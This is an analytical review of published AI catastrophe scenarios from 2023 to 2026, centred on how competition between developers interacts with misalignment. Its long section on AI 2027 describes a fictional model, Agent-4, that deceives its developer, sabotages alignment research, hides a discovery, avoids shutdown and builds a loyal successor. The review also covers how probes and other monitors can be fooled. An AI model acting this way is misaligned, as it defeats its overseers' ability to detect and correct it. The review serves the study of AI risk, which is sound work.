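# Race dynamics and misalignment in published AI catastrophe scenarios, 2023–2026

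## What the scenarios claim and the terms they use

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently take control of the world from it. Researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies published many of them between 2023 and 2026. Several widely read ones combine competition with misalignment. Competition between companies, or between the United States and China, leads a developer to keep using a model that shows signs of pursuing its own goals, and to give it more power until people can no longer stop it. It is hard to tell how much the competition contributes to the disaster, because a developer with no rivals could also build a misaligned model.

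### The main works

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is two months ahead of a Chinese rival when its researchers become suspicious of their newest model. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to avoid the race. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI called Sable that escapes its developer and takes over. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, makes MIRI's case without a story. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, sorts bad futures into families and describes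 *AI 2027* as much more realistic than the Sable story. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, gave three lectures on AI takeover, which appeared as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

Other writers deal with the race itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) urges the United States to stay ahead and use its advantage for safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to hold back each other's most dangerous AI projects. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the trade-off between speed and caution mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build artificial general intelligence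 (AGI), a system that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend the case to international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), where they warn that a race could end in defeat by a rival, war or loss of control over AI.

### Scenario, forecast and argument

A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, with dates or in order, that is specific enough for a reader to object to a particular step. A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome. An argument gives reasons why an outcome follows from certain premises, and doesn't need dates or characters.

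The published works mix these forms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call *AI 2027* their best guess and say they aim at predictive accuracy, but they also describe it as one of many possible futures. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then a more hopeful one in which it slows down. They say slowing down is the better of the two choices, but neither ending is a policy proposal. *AI 2040* recommends the deal between the two governments and predicts only the effects that follow from it. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, gives planners a range of scenarios, each with two endings. In one of them, "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and never becomes general.

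Kokotajlo's group defends writing scenarios because a policy that sounds good in outline often proves unworkable when someone tries to write down, step by step, how it would succeed. But a vivid story can also keep readers from noticing a gap in the reasoning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step in a path to catastrophe needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. A sequence of events is also never more probable than its least probable step.

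### Why developers cannot set or check a model's goals

A large language model is a neural network that acquires its behaviour in training, unlike ordinary software, whose rules programmers write. Nobody writes the model's goals into it. The developer first trains the network to predict enormous amounts of text, then to respond to instructions and complete tasks. Many developers also write a document of rules and principles, which *AI 2027* calls the Spec, and train the model to follow it. The developer can observe that the model follows the Spec in the cases tried so far, but cannot yet look inside the network to confirm that it will do so in other cases.

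Part of the problem is that trainers reward a measurable proxy for what they want, and Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The reward also depends on what a model does, not why it does it. A model that has honesty as a goal and a model that has learned which statements graders check may answer identically throughout training and behave differently only in a situation that training never covered. Testing does not settle which kind of model it is, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. In *AI 2027*, one model fabricates data less often as its honesty training continues, but OpenBrain's researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Christiano sees something similar in existing models, which sometimes respond to a penalty for cheating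 by cheating more cleverly.

*AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models reason in a form that people cannot read. It concedes that if models still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning when they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the scenario would have to be more optimistic.

Misalignment means that a model has goals or tendencies that differ from those its developer intended. The word covers a wide range of behavior. In *AI 2027*, an earlier model flatters its users and hides its failures but otherwise does its job, while a later one is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it distinguishes its own aims from the company's and knowingly works against the company. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers who worry mainly about takeover define a misaligned system differently, as one that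 optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. They use "deceptive alignment" to describe a system that hides its long-term objectives until people can no longer interfere.

Evidence of the mild form therefore does not establish the adversarial one, and an essay on Windows on Theory bases an objection on this difference. It argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but its failures stay connected to the task and do not serve a hidden goal. If that holds, one model can monitor another with little danger that the two will collude. The essay does not claim that it will hold for more capable systems. Christiano is less reassured. He thinks the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the cluster running their evaluation, unfolded almost like a takeover attempt, though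 the agents neither treated humans as obstacles nor aimed at full control.

Nobody can inspect a model's goals directly, so developers have to rely on warning signs, which are evidence, short of proof, that a model is misaligned or out of control. For example, a monitoring tool known for false alarms may report that a model's internal activity resembles plans for deception.

### Races and leads

A race is a contest in which developers or states believe that reaching a capability first matters a great deal, and adjust their speed to that of their rivals. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain is in two races at once, one against a Chinese company and one against its American competitors.

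The belief that winning the race brings a decisive prize is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that the first AGI may be harmless and that dangerous misalignment may arise only in more powerful successors. The winner would then still face the risk of catastrophe, which would limit what it could do with its victory.

A lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. *AI 2027* places other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain at the start, and its Chinese rival six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind from August 2027. A lead of a few months can be a large gap in capability when AI is speeding up research. By August 2027 in the scenario, AI systems have made algorithmic research ten times faster on the Chinese side and twenty-five times faster on the American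 side, so two months of research produces about twenty months of unaided algorithmic progress at the Chinese pace and about fifty at the American pace.

A developer with a lead can use the extra time to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. Kokotajlo's group doubts this will happen. In *AI 2040*, they expect the winner of the race to have only a small lead, and they do not expect the winner to slow down alone.

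### The six links

The claim that a race and a misaligned model together produce a catastrophe consists of six causal links, each with its own conditions.

1. Rivals are close and know it. The leader's advantage must be short compared with the time that extra safety work would take, and the leader must believe that it is. An exaggerated estimate of a rival has the same effect on the leader's decisions as an accurate one.

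2. Closeness reduces safety effort, meaning the time, staff, computing power or performance that a developer gives up to make a model safer or to check it. The effort must cost something that a rival could exploit, and the developer must be both free to cut it and willing to have paid for it otherwise. Rendall and colleagues regard the cost as plain: building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. *AI 2027* lists the whole link among its takeaways as a flat prediction. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, likewise traced severe harms back to corner-cutting under competition, but that is a single person's judgement.

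3. The reduced effort leaves a model misaligned. More effort must have been able to prevent the misalignment or expose it. The link fails if alignment is so easy that a hurried developer manages it, and it fails equally if alignment is so hard that an unhurried one does not. Windows on Theory takes a position between these, holding that developers can make misalignment shrink as capabilities grow, given execution and investment. *AI 2027* blames the failure partly on people's inability to tell success from failure and partly on their unwillingness to trade performance for safety. Only the unwillingness has much to do with rivals.

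4. Warning signs appear, but use of the model continues. The model must be less than perfect at concealment, the evidence must reach those who decide and stay weak enough to dispute, and fear of the rival must tip the decision. Other motives can tip it too: in *AI 2027* the executives and defence officials who make the choice stand to lose a great deal of power if they slow down.

5. Rivalry gives the model more autonomy and power. Governments and companies must hand over more than profit and convenience would have led them to hand over anyway. This usually begins with internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for building the next model. *AI 2027* is candid about the weak spot here. Its AI cites the race with China to win wider deployment, but its human overseers wanted that deployment in any case.

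6. The model uses that power against people. Its goals must conflict with human interests, it must be capable enough to prevail, and every attempt to stop it must fail. Hostility is unnecessary, since a system could do the damage by consuming resources that people need. An extinction claim carries a further burden, which Sienicki and Sienicki spell out: it has to explain why scattered populations could not survive and adapt. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the link altogether. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees the biggest danger in centralized control of AI.

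### Three roles for a race

A race is a necessary cause if the disaster would not happen without it. It is an aggravating cause if the disaster could happen anyway but the race makes it more likely, earlier or worse. In some scenarios the race is a background detail that a writer could delete without changing the outcome.

One can test whether a scenario depends on a race by removing the race, keeping everything else the same (the developer's methods, its ambitions, the difficulty of alignment), and asking whether the disaster still follows. The argument of *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, is almost unchanged by this test. It claims that AI will not stop at human-level ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals and very likely the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. None of these premises depends on a rival. A lone developer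 could in principle wait for better methods, though, and a race is one reason why nobody waits. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some who expect extinction also argue that competition encourages cutting corners on safety, which raises a risk that they think exists without it.

Christiano thinks faster AI development makes a takeover more likely. He puts the chance at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes it would be lower if they went more slowly, but still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He describes these estimates as subjective. A race is only one reason developers hurry.

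*AI 2027* is harder to classify. Its two endings don't provide a removal test, because the Chinese rival is equally close in both and they differ in the decision about the suspect model. Without the rival, OpenBrain's leadership would lose its main reason for keeping that model in service, but the researchers would still have no way to read the model's goals. The American competitors would also remain, so the test has to specify which race it removes. On this reading, the race with China is close to a necessary cause of the decision to continue, and at most an aggravating cause of the misalignment.

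## Frameworks that connect racing, misuse and rogue AI

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* follow one chain of events. Other researchers list the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe and ask how one makes another more likely. In several of these frameworks, a race raises the chance of more than one kind of catastrophe, including some that involve no misaligned model.

### How the frameworks sort the risks

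*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four sources of risk. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do great harm, for example by designing a pathogen. An AI race is competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organizational risks are accidents at the developer, such as the leak of a dangerous model. Rogue AIs pursue goals of their own and escape human control. The causes are, respectively, an intention, an environment, an accident and a property of the AI system. Because a race is part of the environment in which people make decisions, it can affect the other three risks.

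Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of societal-scale risks in the same year. It sorts risks by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one body, and whether they act deliberately. Racing is not one of the categories. An unsafe system that one company knowingly releases is classified separately from a harm to which many companies each contribute a little. The taxonomy helps identify who could have prevented a disaster, but it is less useful for judging whether one disaster makes another more likely.

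In a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, groups bad outcomes into families that can overlap. They are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power in a few people, a global shift toward authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the hot mess is the most likely form, but he doesn't work out how the factors would interact.

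### How a race raises the other risks

Hendrycks and colleagues give three hypothetical examples of how sources of AI risk can combine. In one, a company under competitive pressure saves money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it. In another, competition and a poor safety culture lead a research team to mistake general progress in capability for progress in safety. Models then improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and puts more pressure on rivals, until a developer releases a system that it cannot control. In the third, a military arms race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so a later loss of control kills more people. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how likely any step is.

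The general claim that competition makes companies neglect safety has better support. Ford developed the Pinto on a 25-month schedule while losing customers to foreign imports, and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Union Carbide neglected maintenance and training at its Bhopal plant as profits fell, and the 1984 gas leak killed thousands.

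These cases show that competition can have this effect, but not how often it does, because they were chosen for ending in disaster. The paper also includes counterexamples. The space race had largely died down when NASA launched Challenger in 1986, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl without international competition. The paper also counts the 1979 anthrax release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, as a case with little competitive pressure, although the laboratory was part of the Cold War. Organizations can evidently neglect safety without a rival, so a race is at most an aggravating cause of accidents.

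Another of their arguments concerns incentives. Suppose military leaders see a 10% chance that more autonomous weapons will escape control and cause extinction, and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. If the weapons eliminated the risk of defeat, the leaders would build them as long as they considered extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. But their opponents reason the same way, so both sides build the weapons and face the added risk, and neither gains much.

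Competition might also affect which goals a model has, as well as whether its developer notices bad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the theory of natural selection to AI systems, which differ from one another, pass features on to their successors and spread at different rates. A system that breaks the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it. If developers and customers keep whatever performs best and cannot see the lawbreaking, they will end up with more systems that break the law. The evidence is mainly analogies with animals and with recommendation algorithms that become more addictive. The argument is also weaker where customers can detect the cheating, since few businesses want to buy a system that deceives them.

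### Less time for research and diplomacy

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly assume the general claim that racing raises risk, citing earlier authors, including Hendrycks and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, cite that paper for the claim that a race takes time and resources away from safety research. The agreement among these three works therefore does not amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

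Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for one connection in detail. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which development is safe while a developer's safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, stays above its capability frontier, the level it has reached. Developers use risk evaluation to find out where both are, and "capability restraint" is their ability to slow down or stop when the frontier is about to overtake the range. A race weakens restraint. Much safety research then loses its value, because learning from a test that a model is dangerous helps little if the company will release it anyway.

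They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it for safety work, before a more dangerous one replaces it. This assumes that the company does not also double its safety work per month. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models, both to experiment on and to do some of the research, so slower development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that competition draws people and AI systems toward capability work. Whether it does depends on how companies behave, which cannot be determined from the model.

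Their case is easier to accept for tasks that technical progress cannot do. Parliaments need time to pass laws, as do governments to negotiate. A race also gives developers a reason to be secretive, which makes it harder for the public to judge what they are doing.

Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers: defeat, war and loss of control. Defeat follows from the definition of a race, since at most one side can win. They say more about war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and may tempt governments to let machines decide on nuclear launches. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. And a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. They base these mechanisms mostly on international relations theory and past arms races. They also report doubts. For example, the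 political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

The risk of losing control of AI depends on how many developers there are as well as how fast they move. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The problem of the least cautious developer would remain even if the leading companies stopped racing each other.

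### A worked example: the stolen model

The leak described by Hendrycks and colleagues can lead to catastrophe in two ways. Suppose a company that is a few months ahead spends money on computing power instead of security. A thief then copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it.

The race may not be the cause of weak security at AI companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that these companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They think a company could not reach level four or five within a few months. This leaves companies open to theft, but it doesn't show that competition is why their security is weak. Rivalry also gives a company a motive to protect its secrets. It might guard its research ideas closely and still put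 off the slow work of securing its data centres. If it would have put off that work even without rivals, the race did not contribute to any theft that followed.

After the theft, the company can no longer monitor how people use the copy or cut off those who abuse it. If the thief is a terrorist group, the danger depends on how much the model adds to what the group could already do. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though attackers may adopt it sooner. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage against biological and chemical attacks, although attackers must also obtain materials and make and distribute the weapons without being detected. He argues that defenders can often prevail if they have much more computing power than attackers, which would limit what a thief could do with the weights alone.

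A stolen copy of a model can also lead to a loss of control that the thief never wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a bad actor may give AI agents ambitious goals and little supervision, because unrestricted agents get more done. Such agents might seek power to reach those goals, even if the model was not misaligned when it was stolen. If it was misaligned, the thief may not know about the warning signs its developer saw.

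Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival state or company can catch up at once if it steals a model and is able to run and improve it, so no developer is likely to keep a huge lead. The company that built the model then has a closer rival and a stronger reason to hurry its next one. This raises its own risk of losing control, even if nobody misuses the stolen model.

### Independent risks with a shared cause

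One theft can lead to both disasters, so their probabilities are connected. In an invented example, the chance of a theft is 20%. After a theft, misuse and loss of control each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and neither affects the other. Without a theft, neither happens. Each catastrophe then has a 10% chance overall. Treating them as independent would give a 1% chance of both and a 19% chance of at least one, but the correct figures are 5% and 15%. The shared cause makes it more likely that both catastrophes happen, and also more likely that neither does. Preventing the theft would prevent both.

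*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) lists five risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a collapse of society after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what their users want. The paper calls these risks independent, meaning that they depend on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. A race could still raise all five. Some may also trade off against each other. If AI reliably obeys its owners, takeover becomes less likely, but misuse by the owners may become more likely.

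Their list of five risks also supports a further objection to the idea that the winner of the race takes all. Supporters of racing expect that a country which builds AGI first, and aligns it, can safely use it for whatever it wants. But alignment addresses only one of the five risks. A frightened rival may still attack, institutions may still break down under rapid change, and people may still gradually hand over power. Misuse is a weaker example, because a government that wants to dominate others may see domination as the prize.

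The argument is also weaker if a rival races anyway, because most of these risks then exist whatever a country does, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept. They do not say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* quantifies the risk from competition itself through a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example,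 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the 100 million deaths in *Against racing to AGI*.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause catastrophic harm if current practices continue, and 7% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. But the definition they rated already included the claim that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the figures measure the experts' concern about a race and cannot confirm that it has this effect.

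The percentages for different risks also cannot simply be added up, because the study put overlapping risks under separate labels and did not ask how likely they were to occur together, though it describes catastrophic outcomes as probably correlated. The percentages may be too high, since people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

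### When reducing one risk raises another

If a race increases several risks, slowing it should reduce all of them, but governments' choice of method matters because, as Barak warns, a measure against one bad outcome can make another more likely. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also gives those few more power over everyone else. Barak is wary of measures that reduce competition among AI providers, and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He works for one of those providers, though the trade-off exists regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries could develop advanced AI in a single joint project, as they do particle physics at CERN. That would remove much of the race, but the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled the project.

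Public warnings can have mixed effects too. Rendall and colleagues think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such governments would do too little about rogue AI, but they would also be less likely to go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

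## The decision to keep a suspect model running in AI 2027

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in general terms that a race makes developers neglect safety. *AI 2027* follows one developer to one decision, so a reader can ask at each step whether the race was responsible, or whether commercial interest, ambiguous evidence or poor judgement was. The decision comes in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using its newest model, Agent-4.

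### How Agent-4 acquires its own goals

OpenBrain builds its models mainly to speed up its own AI research and so stay ahead. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is hard to supervise partly because of a design choice OpenBrain makes in March, when it builds its predecessor, Agent-3. A language model normally carries its reasoning forward by writing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 bits. Agent-3 instead passes a list of several thousand numbers from one step to the next, which can hold over a thousand times more but which people cannot read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this "neuralese", and they expect companies to adopt it once the performance gain outweighs the extra training cost. A company without rivals would want that gain too, so commercial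 interest is enough to explain this step, though the race adds urgency.

OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. Later training on long, difficult tasks wears that character away. The model may adopt a looser idea of honesty, in which a convenient turn of phrase does not count as a lie. It may decide that being helpful sometimes justifies lying. It may also begin gathering resources and flattering people to do its job, then come to do these things for their own sake, because reasoning back to the original purpose uses computation and training gradually removes that reasoning.

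Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training. Only a small part of the training aims at honesty, and outside a narrow area where trainers can check the answers, a statement that merely looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Copies of Agent-3 help grade Agent-4 but understand less and less of what it does. The resulting Agent-4 collective wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, though single copies do not mind being switched off. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. It plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to the collective, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that could expose it.

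The main cause of the decision is that nobody can check a model's goals. Rivalry may explain why so little of the training is for honesty, but nobody in the story proposes more honesty training and is overruled because of China. Poor judgement also plays a part. In April, the general attitude at OpenBrain is that the methods seem to work, so the burden of proof is on the critics. No available test can settle the matter, so putting the burden on the critics decides it in favour of the methods.

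The particular goals that *AI 2027* gives the model are a guess. Co-author Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave them a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The hypothesis was that AI systems would come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. The low probability weakens the scenario less than it seems to, because other goals could also lead a model to deceive its developer. But some goals would not, and a model that only wanted high marks on its current task, for example, would have little reason to plan for its successor's loyalties.

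### Why the evidence is inconclusive

Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that some copies of Agent-4 do better on certain alignment tasks when random noise is added to their internal workings. Noise should normally make a model worse, and on most other tasks it does not help. One explanation is that Agent-4 has been subtly sabotaging the work and the noise disrupts the sabotage. But the result could also be one of the many unexplained quirks in AI research, such as prompts that work better than others for no apparent reason.

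The second sign comes from probes, detectors trained to recognise the internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour. They fire when Agent-4 thinks about deception or takeover, which its alignment research for OpenBrain requires. They sometimes fire during unrelated work too, which is harder to explain, but the probes are known for false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm is false.

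The researchers also study "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately misaligned. These experiments give reasonably clear evidence that an adversarial model would stay adversarial through OpenBrain's training and that the company would not be able to tell. They do not show that Agent-4 is adversarial, but they mean that its good test results are little evidence that it is aligned. The staged temptations that OpenBrain uses as tests also provide little evidence, because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work and Agent-4 recognises them.

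Weak signs can add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the researchers start with a 10% suspicion that Agent-4 is scheming, and that the noise result and the alarms are each three times as likely if it is scheming as if it is not. If the two signs are independent, they raise the probability to 50%. If one innocent cause could explain both, the figure may be closer to 25%. Neither figure is proof, but either would be a good reason to take the model off sensitive work. The less worried researchers in the story argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that Agent-4 probably could not do much harm under monitoring on secure computers. They are right that the evidence is inconclusive, but deciding to continue on that basis is a judgement about who should bear the risk.

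The assumption that OpenBrain finds these signs at all is optimistic. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" nobody would catch the scheming, because Agent-4 is better than people at AI research and it is uncertain how hard the leading company would look. OpenBrain has about ten researchers with the relevant experience and access.

The summary on the AI 2027 website presents stronger evidence against the model than the committee has in the full story. In the summary, researchers discover before the decision that the model has lied to them about research that could expose it. In the full story, they discover this only in the ending where the committee votes to slow down. The weaker evidence in the full story makes a vote to continue easier to understand.

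### From the memo to the vote

OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to put Agent-4 aside until the team can run more tests. It also wants to go back to Agent-3 and design a system that is easier to understand, even if it is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but they object that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. They fear a pause could hand China the lead and control over the future.

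The influence of the race with China is clearest in this decision. The race had already made a pause harder, because OpenBrain had put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity partly to keep Chinese hackers out. OpenBrain's American competitors matter much less. In July they had only just approached what OpenBrain could do in January, and nobody mentions them in the debate.

A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House, worried about misalignment, jobs and OpenBrain's growing power, sets up a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Although the leak adds no new evidence, this committee now decides what to do about Agent-4.

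The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government either attacked the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. But China had sought an arms control treaty in August, without success, and is now among the countries calling for a pause. American officials have some reason for distrust, since a trailing country gains when the leader stops, and Chinese propaganda bots are helping stir up public anger. Still, nobody in the story finds out whether the offer is serious. The race constrains the committee partly because its members assume that it cannot be stopped.

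The CEO, who pretends to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. Experiments with model organisms had already suggested that this kind of training and monitoring could neither remove a hidden goal nor reliably reveal one. The race explains why the committee would prefer the compromise to a pause, but not why anyone believes it would work. The members' own interests may help to explain that belief, since they would lose power by slowing down.

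The committee votes 6–4 to keep the model running. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so in this scenario race pressure only has to decide a close vote.

OpenBrain then changes some of the rules in its Spec and retrains Agent-4 slightly, and the warning signs go away. Retraining a model until warning signs disappear rewards any change that removes them, including better concealment. OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that the problem is fixed. Agent-4 becomes more careful and builds an Agent-5 that is loyal to it, and the story ends with human extinction.

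### The same evidence and a different vote

In the other ending, the committee has the same information but votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. The copies have to maintain their earlier lies and invent new ones, which the alignment team collects to train a lie detector.

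OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same detailed questions about its research. Because the versions cannot coordinate, their answers contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read a neural network's internal workings and had hidden the solution so that it could use it on Agent-5. This finding convinces OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

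The researchers needed to restrict Agent-4 for only a short time to turn ambiguous signs into convincing evidence. The committee that voted to continue could have ordered the same restriction and interrogation as a limited test before making a final decision. AI 2027 presents the choice as racing or slowing down, which leaves out the value of gathering evidence first, though OpenBrain depends so heavily on Agent-4 that even a test would have reduced its lead.

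OpenBrain next builds Safer-1, which thinks in readable English and speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, since its training is largely the same, but people can now see how. By January 2028, OpenBrain has used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The Oversight Committee keeps control of its successors, so "human control" in this ending means control by a small group of executives and officials, who happen to use their power in ways largely good for the world.

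DeepCent faces a similar choice in this ending, and the race explains its behaviour more fully than it explains the committee's vote. OpenBrain was ahead and could choose to slow down, but DeepCent would fall further behind if it did. Its managers know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has the same problem, so they look for a quick alignment method that reduces performance only slightly. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and picks a method that seems likely to work, but the resulting model is misaligned.

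Competition also shortens OpenBrain's checks in the hopeful ending. In April 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligent system whose safety case was written mostly by AI systems. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Much the same reasoning leads to disaster in the other ending. Here the decision turns out well because Safer-4 is aligned, though nobody at OpenBrain could confirm that at the time.

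### Whether a few months are enough

The contrast between the endings depends on the assumption that people can learn to align a successor in about three months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors defend this assumption in an appendix to *AI 2027*. They write that AI systems do all of the coding and most of the thinking, and that hundreds of top researchers would need many years without AI. If alignment research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, three months at Safer-1's speed would amount to five years of ordinary research.

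More alignment work might not make a suspect model safe, because someone has to judge whether a proposed solution is good or only looks good. In the ending where OpenBrain races, this problem holds back the human researchers, who cannot trust Agent-3's judgement. AI 2027 proposes that readable reasoning makes the judging easier. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain tries many training methods, reads the thoughts of the resulting models, compares them with the Spec and tries again. It also uses far more of its computing power for alignment training, perhaps 40% instead of 1%. Once it has a model it can trust, that model supervises a smarter and less readable one, which supervises the next.

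The plan requires the model's thoughts to stay honest. If OpenBrain keeps whichever training method produces thoughts that match the Spec, it could end up with a method that produces good goals or one that only produces good-looking thoughts. AI 2027 proposes some precautions, such as never training the thoughts to look nice and rewording them so that a model cannot hide messages in them. It suggests that such systems will need more intense techniques, which researchers will probably have developed, or at least explored, by 2027.

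Researchers at MIRI think alignment is much harder than the slowdown ending suggests. A method that works on systems people can still correct may fail on the first system they can't correct. AI 2027 acknowledges part of this. Safer-3 is no longer fully readable, and the alignment team knows it has only one chance with Safer-4, because it would discover any misalignment too late. The ending also depends on a lot of luck, since Agent-4 had already made the key discovery and people could understand it. If MIRI is right, the vote to slow down would delay the disaster by only a few months unless it led to a much longer halt.

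Even under AI 2027's own assumptions, the safety work takes longer than OpenBrain's lead lasts. OpenBrain is two months ahead at the time of the vote, but DeepCent catches up by December, a month before Safer-2 is ready. OpenBrain recovers only because the government has meanwhile given it the computing power of its American competitors, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. A leader without that extra computing power would have faced the same choice as DeepCent.

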